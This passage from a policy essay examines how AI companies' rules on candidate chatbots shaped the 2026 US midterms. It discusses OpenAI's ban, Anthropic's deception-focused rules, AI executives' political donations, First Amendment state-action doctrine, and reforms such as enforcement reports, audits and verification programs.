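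Public bodies have also left a gap for companies to fill. The FEC had no quorum during the 2026 campaign, Congress has passed no law on candidate deepfakes, and no state is known to have convicted anyone under its own deepfake law. Two FEC members, Lindenbaum and Broussard, warned in 2024 that regulators could not manage alone. That gap is a good argument for private rules against fraud. It doesn't justify a ban on labeled candidate bots, because most states with deepfake laws considered labeled media and decided to allow it.

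Finally, a company may choose its customers. A print shop can turn down political work because the owner dislikes politics. Similarly, Bernard notes that after OpenAI began showing ads in some of its products, it decided not to accept political ones during the 2026 campaign. A provider also has a reputation to protect, since people may blame it when a bot says something appalling in a candidate's voice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social network's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression. It is unsettled whether renting out a language model is expression too. Even if it is, that would only establish OpenAI's right to have the ban, which could still be bad for elections.

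### Objections from candidates and voters

Voters chose neither OpenAI's rules nor newspapers' advertising policies, but a newspaper's policy affects one town or one country, while OpenAI's rules apply wherever it has customers. The company is not known to have consulted the public about its definition of campaigning, whereas Brazil's electoral court and the FEC both invited public comments before making their decisions. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) argues that governments, researchers, workers, civil society and the public should shape the future of AI, "not any one company or organization". OpenAI could start with its rule on candidate bots, by publishing a draft months before the next federal election and answering the comments.

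Another criticism, that companies can change their rules without notice, is only partly true. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on 21 October 2026, 30 days before they took effect, according to its changelog, and Anthropic also gave notice of its revision. But OpenAI edited the help article that defines political campaigning in June and again by September, during the campaign, without listing the changes. A company can also reverse a rule entirely under a new owner or after a change of mood. Twitter banned political ads in 2019 and began allowing them again in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. Public rules are not always more stable. Brazil's court narrowed its own deepfake ban a month before the vote.

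The providers have no good answer to the complaint that they rarely publish reasons or enforcement data. In the DonBot case, the only public explanation comes from the man OpenAI banned. A company has grounds for hiding how it detects violations, because people would use the information to avoid detection, but that doesn't justify hiding how many campaign accounts it closed or which clause each one broke.

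A ban on campaign bots probably hurts challengers more than incumbents. A sitting member of Congress already has staff to answer voters and gets calls from reporters. The bots that OpenAI stopped in 2024 promoted a challenger to a sitting president, a library worker running for mayor, and an independent running against a congressman. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers also use more AI than incumbents in their ordinary campaign material. But OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for research, budgeting and speechwriting, which probably helps a campaign with three employees more than one with thirty. The net effect may well be small, but nobody has measured it.

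People who lose access can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, as DonBot's maker did. This makes OpenAI's ban less effective, but it also makes it harder to argue that the ban silences candidates or gives OpenAI control over election speech.

But not everyone will bother to switch. A candidate who wants an honest, labeled bot may read the rules and give up, or may rely on a contractor that then refuses political work, as Delphi did after its suspension. Someone who means to deceive voters has already decided to break rules and will look for a tool without any. A broad ban may therefore remove more honest bots than deceptive ones. Rules directed at deception, like Anthropic's, block fewer honest bots, but a determined deceiver can evade them just as easily.

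### Political money at the AI companies

Federal law bars the FEC's staff from taking an active part in partisan campaigns, but no such rule applies to the people who run AI companies, some of whom spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

Two networks of super PACs account for much of that money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

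The table sets the donations beside each provider's rule on candidate bots. A dash means that no figure is known.

| Provider | The company's money | Money from its leaders | Rule on labeled candidate bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None to super PACs or candidates, by its own account in June 2026 | $25 million to Leading the Future from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Banned |
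| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit, with a ban on using it to elect candidates | $1 million to Public First from chief executive Dario Amodei; $250,000 to a Republican super PAC from co-founder Tom Brown | Apparently allowed if the candidate approves |
| xAI | – | More than $400 million from Elon Musk to the midterms | No clear election rule |

On 1 June, OpenAI issued a statement responding to questions about Leading the Future. The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it had no employee-funded political committee, and that Brockman's donations were personal. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or know much about how the group operated.

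That was accurate as far as is known, but it did not settle the matter even inside the company. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman wrote to employees ten days later that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company", and that he had no plans to give more. The super PAC had told The New York Times to expect a second $25 million. The following month, some of the company's staff pledged a combined $200,000-plus to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the other side of the debate.

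Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had doubled its support for Public First Action to $40 million, and that the nonprofit could use neither donation to influence the election of any candidate. But the same nonprofit is tied to three super PACs that back candidates (Axios, 2026). Money given for public education can free other donors' money for elections, even if nobody breaks the condition. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also lists a $1 million donation to Public First from Amodei himself. That donation had no known condition of this kind. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave to the Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republicans.

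One New York primary shows how this spending could affect trust in a provider's rules. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress as a Democrat and lost in June. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of FEC records gives a slightly lower combined figure, $21.3 million. If Bores had put a labeled chatbot on his website using an OpenAI model, OpenAI's rules would have required the company to shut it down. Because OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, few of Bores's supporters would have believed that the company was merely applying its policy.

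The same problem could arise at Anthropic. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First's network spent $600,000 in Colorado opposing Representative Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. Rutinel had sponsored what *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. If Evans's supporters had used Claude to build a labeled bot that imitated Rutinel, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the bot's answers were "fabricated statements", and its policy would have supported either decision.

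OpenAI's blanket ban on campaign bots leaves less room for favoritism, but the company restores some of that room by reserving the right to grant exceptions to partners it approves. Curi describes Musk as by far the biggest donor of the midterms, but his company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has no clear election rule that it could enforce selectively. Any bias at xAI would more likely appear in what Grok says about candidates.

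No provider is known to have stopped a bot to help a candidate it favored. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups opposed to strict regulation struggled to turn their spending into wins, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But even unsuccessful spending can create a conflict of interest. If a company shuts down a candidate's bot and its leaders paid for ads against her, she has reason to suspect its motives, and without enforcement data the company can't easily show that she is wrong.

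### Pressure over political bias

Republican officials have accused AI companies of building models that are biased against conservatives. Bernard thinks this makes any work on elections politically risky for the companies. He cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who gave money in 2020 to help election offices run the vote. The gift was politically neutral, but Donald Trump later threatened him with jail. In July 2025 Trump acted on the complaint about bias by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality".

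The companies now test their models for political balance. Before each launch, Anthropic checks whether Claude treats requests from the left and the right with equal care. It scored Opus 4.7 at 95% and Sonnet 4.6 at 96%. Anthropic and OpenAI count a refusal to discuss some political topics as a fault. Bernard doubts that such refusals are biased and suspects the companies have adopted a conservative view of what censorship is.

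These tests measure what a model says about politics, not whose accounts the company closes. Even a rule applied equally to all accounts could look biased. Nieman Lab reported that most AI ads in the midterms came from Republican-affiliated groups, so a provider that acted against every deceptive ad would probably have acted mostly against Republicans. At the time, an administration that buys the provider's products was accusing the industry of bias, and a provider might quietly do less to avoid that accusation. There is no evidence that any provider has done so, but the companies don't publish the figures that would rule it out.

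### When a private ban becomes state action

Government pressure can also push a company to do more. The Constitution limits "state action," which is conduct the government is responsible for. A private ban normally does not qualify, even when officials approve of it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave such "significant encouragement" that the law must treat the choice as the government's own.

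Courts therefore try to separate persuasion from coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York financial regulator had used her power over insurance companies to make them stop doing business with it. If the head of a federal agency threatened to cancel OpenAI's contracts unless it shut down a bot that mocked the president, the bot's owner would have a similar claim. But the claim would be against the official and would not automatically entitle the owner to use OpenAI's model again.

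Senator Mark Warner's letters to AI companies were persuasion rather than coercion. He asked for stronger measures against deceptive media but is not known to have threatened anyone. A federal appeals court considered a similar letter in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged Amazon to change how it promoted a book that she said spread misinformation about COVID-19. The plaintiffs included Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose campaign chatbot briefly disappeared in 2024. The court found that Warren's letter was probably lawful persuasion, partly because a single senator has no power to punish a company.

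A candidate who sued would also have to show that government pressure caused the ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case against federal officials who had pressed social networks to remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not trace the removals to that pressure. The networks had their own reasons for removing such posts and had often started doing so earlier. OpenAI would have the same defense, since it adopted its campaigning ban before Warner's 2024 letters and no known official demanded it. On the present evidence, the ban is a private decision that a candidate could not challenge under the First Amendment.

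If Congress or a state required providers to refuse campaign bots, the requirement would be a law restricting speech. A court would probably treat it like a direct ban on a candidate's bot, because the First Amendment still applies when a legislature makes a private company such as OpenAI enforce the restriction.

### Whether providers are regulators

Calling OpenAI a "de facto regulator" of campaign bots is only half right. The idea comes from research on social networks. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick showed how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had built systems for governing speech, with detailed rules and staff trained to apply them. She argued that the companies were more than private publishers making editorial choices, and that users had too little power to hold them to account.

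OpenAI fits part of that description. It has written rules, people who investigate violations, penalties and an appeals process. Its decisions also affect people who never dealt with it, such as the clients that Delphi stopped serving.

But OpenAI lacks much of a regulator's power. It cannot fine anyone or demand documents from a competitor, and it has authority only over its own customers. A campaign can escape that authority by switching to another company, but it remains subject to the FEC and to state election law, which applies to everyone in the state. Model providers also have less control over speech than social networks do, because a candidate who loses access to a model can still publish whatever she writes, while one banned from every major network loses her audience.

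OpenAI also lacks the duties and limits that come with public power. The FEC must work within a statute and publish its reasons when it closes a case. People can sue it when it acts unlawfully or fails to act, and no more than three of its six members may belong to the same party. OpenAI can ignore a violation without explaining why. For most of the past two years, however, the FEC has had too few members to carry out its duties.

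In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School describes a contest between governments, the private companies that run the internet's infrastructure, and speakers. Governments that can't easily control speakers pressure the companies instead, and companies that want to avoid trouble may remove more speech than any law requires. An AI model provider is in the same position as a social network. On this view, the main danger is that governments and companies will restrict speech together and neither will be accountable for it.

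### Proposals for reform

The easiest reform would be for providers to publish enforcement reports. A useful report would list the number of campaign accounts the company warned or closed, the rule each one broke, the office and party involved, how the company learned of the bot, and how long it took to act. It would also include the number of appeals and their results. The company could leave out names to protect customers. These reports could show whether OpenAI finds campaign bots only when journalists do, though they would not include bots that nobody found.

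Voluntary reporting by companies would be legally safer than reporting required by a state. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made social networks report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish plain totals would be easier to defend than a duty to explain contested judgments, but it might still face a court challenge.

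Notice and appeal would help candidates more directly. OpenAI already allows appeals but sets no deadline. In the last two months of a campaign, it could promise a written reason when it suspends a bot and a decision on any appeal within 48 hours. It could also leave a labeled, authorized bot online during the appeal, unless the bot was giving false information about how to vote. An honest bot would do little harm in those two days, though an unlabeled deepfake could do more. OpenAI would need enough staff to meet the deadline, but it has few known campaign cases.

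Outside audits could test whether a company enforces its rules evenly. An auditor might build matching bots for a fictional Democrat and a fictional Republican and record how long each one lasted. Researchers who tried this could lose their accounts, because OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic requires permission before anyone deliberately bypasses its safeguards. Both companies would have to exempt approved auditors, and not only friendly ones. Anthropic has published the method and data for its test of political balance so that others can repeat it, but outsiders would need access to a company's records to repeat its decisions about accounts.

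Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing individual decisions does little to improve a system that makes millions of them, and that outsiders should examine how the company designed the system. Her argument is a reason to put audits ahead of appeals. It is strongest for automatic refusals, such as the 250,000 image requests that ChatGPT turned down before the 2024 election. It is weaker for candidate bots, because providers are known to have stopped only a handful and each decision can affect a whole campaign.

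An independent review board would reduce the conflict of interest. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, can overrule the company on individual posts. In February 2024 it ruled on a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos in which people seemed to say things they had not said, so the board let the video stay up. But it called the rule "incoherent", and within months Meta announced broader labels for manipulated media. The board improved the rule, but its decision came about nine months after the video appeared. A board for candidate bots would have to decide within days, and it would also need power over account closures. It could not make the rules democratic, because the company would still write them.

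Legislators could reduce the need for private rules by passing narrow laws against deception, as Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend. They note that the judge who struck down California's AB 2839 suggested that a narrow rule on false voting information could survive in court. Such laws would apply whatever tool someone used, including an open-weight model. But Powers Gardner and Cleland's proposal focuses on candidates, committees and paid consultants, so it might not cover an anonymous volunteer. It also requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, which would rarely be possible when a chatbot made the statement up. Providers' rules against misleading bots would still be useful in those cases.

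A federal law may be more likely after the midterms, because Democrats won control of Congress and a Democratic senator sponsors the main bill. The bill has also had Republican support, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The most ambitious proposal is to give candidates a legal right to run labeled bots. The First Amendment already gives them this right against the government, but a right against providers would force OpenAI to serve campaigns it does not want. Broadcasting offers a precedent, because federal law requires stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, and the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in *CBS v. FCC* (1981). But in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized. Courts have justified the special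 rules for broadcasters partly by the scarcity of frequencies. Language models are not scarce in that way, so a court would probably be more sympathetic to OpenAI than to a television station.

A provider forced to serve candidates would also want protection from lawsuits over what the candidates' bots said. Broadcasters have had similar protection since 1959, when the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue a station for defamation over a candidate's speech that the law required it to carry. Extending this protection to chatbots would be harder, because a model composes its own words instead of just transmitting the candidate's. Anthropic and others also appear to allow labeled bots, and as long as they do, a candidate whom OpenAI refuses can still have one, which makes such a far-reaching law hard to justify.

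Providers could offer candidates most of the same benefit through a verification program. Anthropic already lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. With a similar program, providers could tell an authorized avatar from a prank by checking that the campaign is registered with election officials and that the candidate has approved the bot. OpenAI could use its existing power to grant exceptions, provided it offered every candidate on the ballot the same published terms. The terms could require a label in every conversation, accurate voting information from an official source and a record of the bot's answers that outsiders could inspect. That record would have to exclude voters' messages to protect their privacy.
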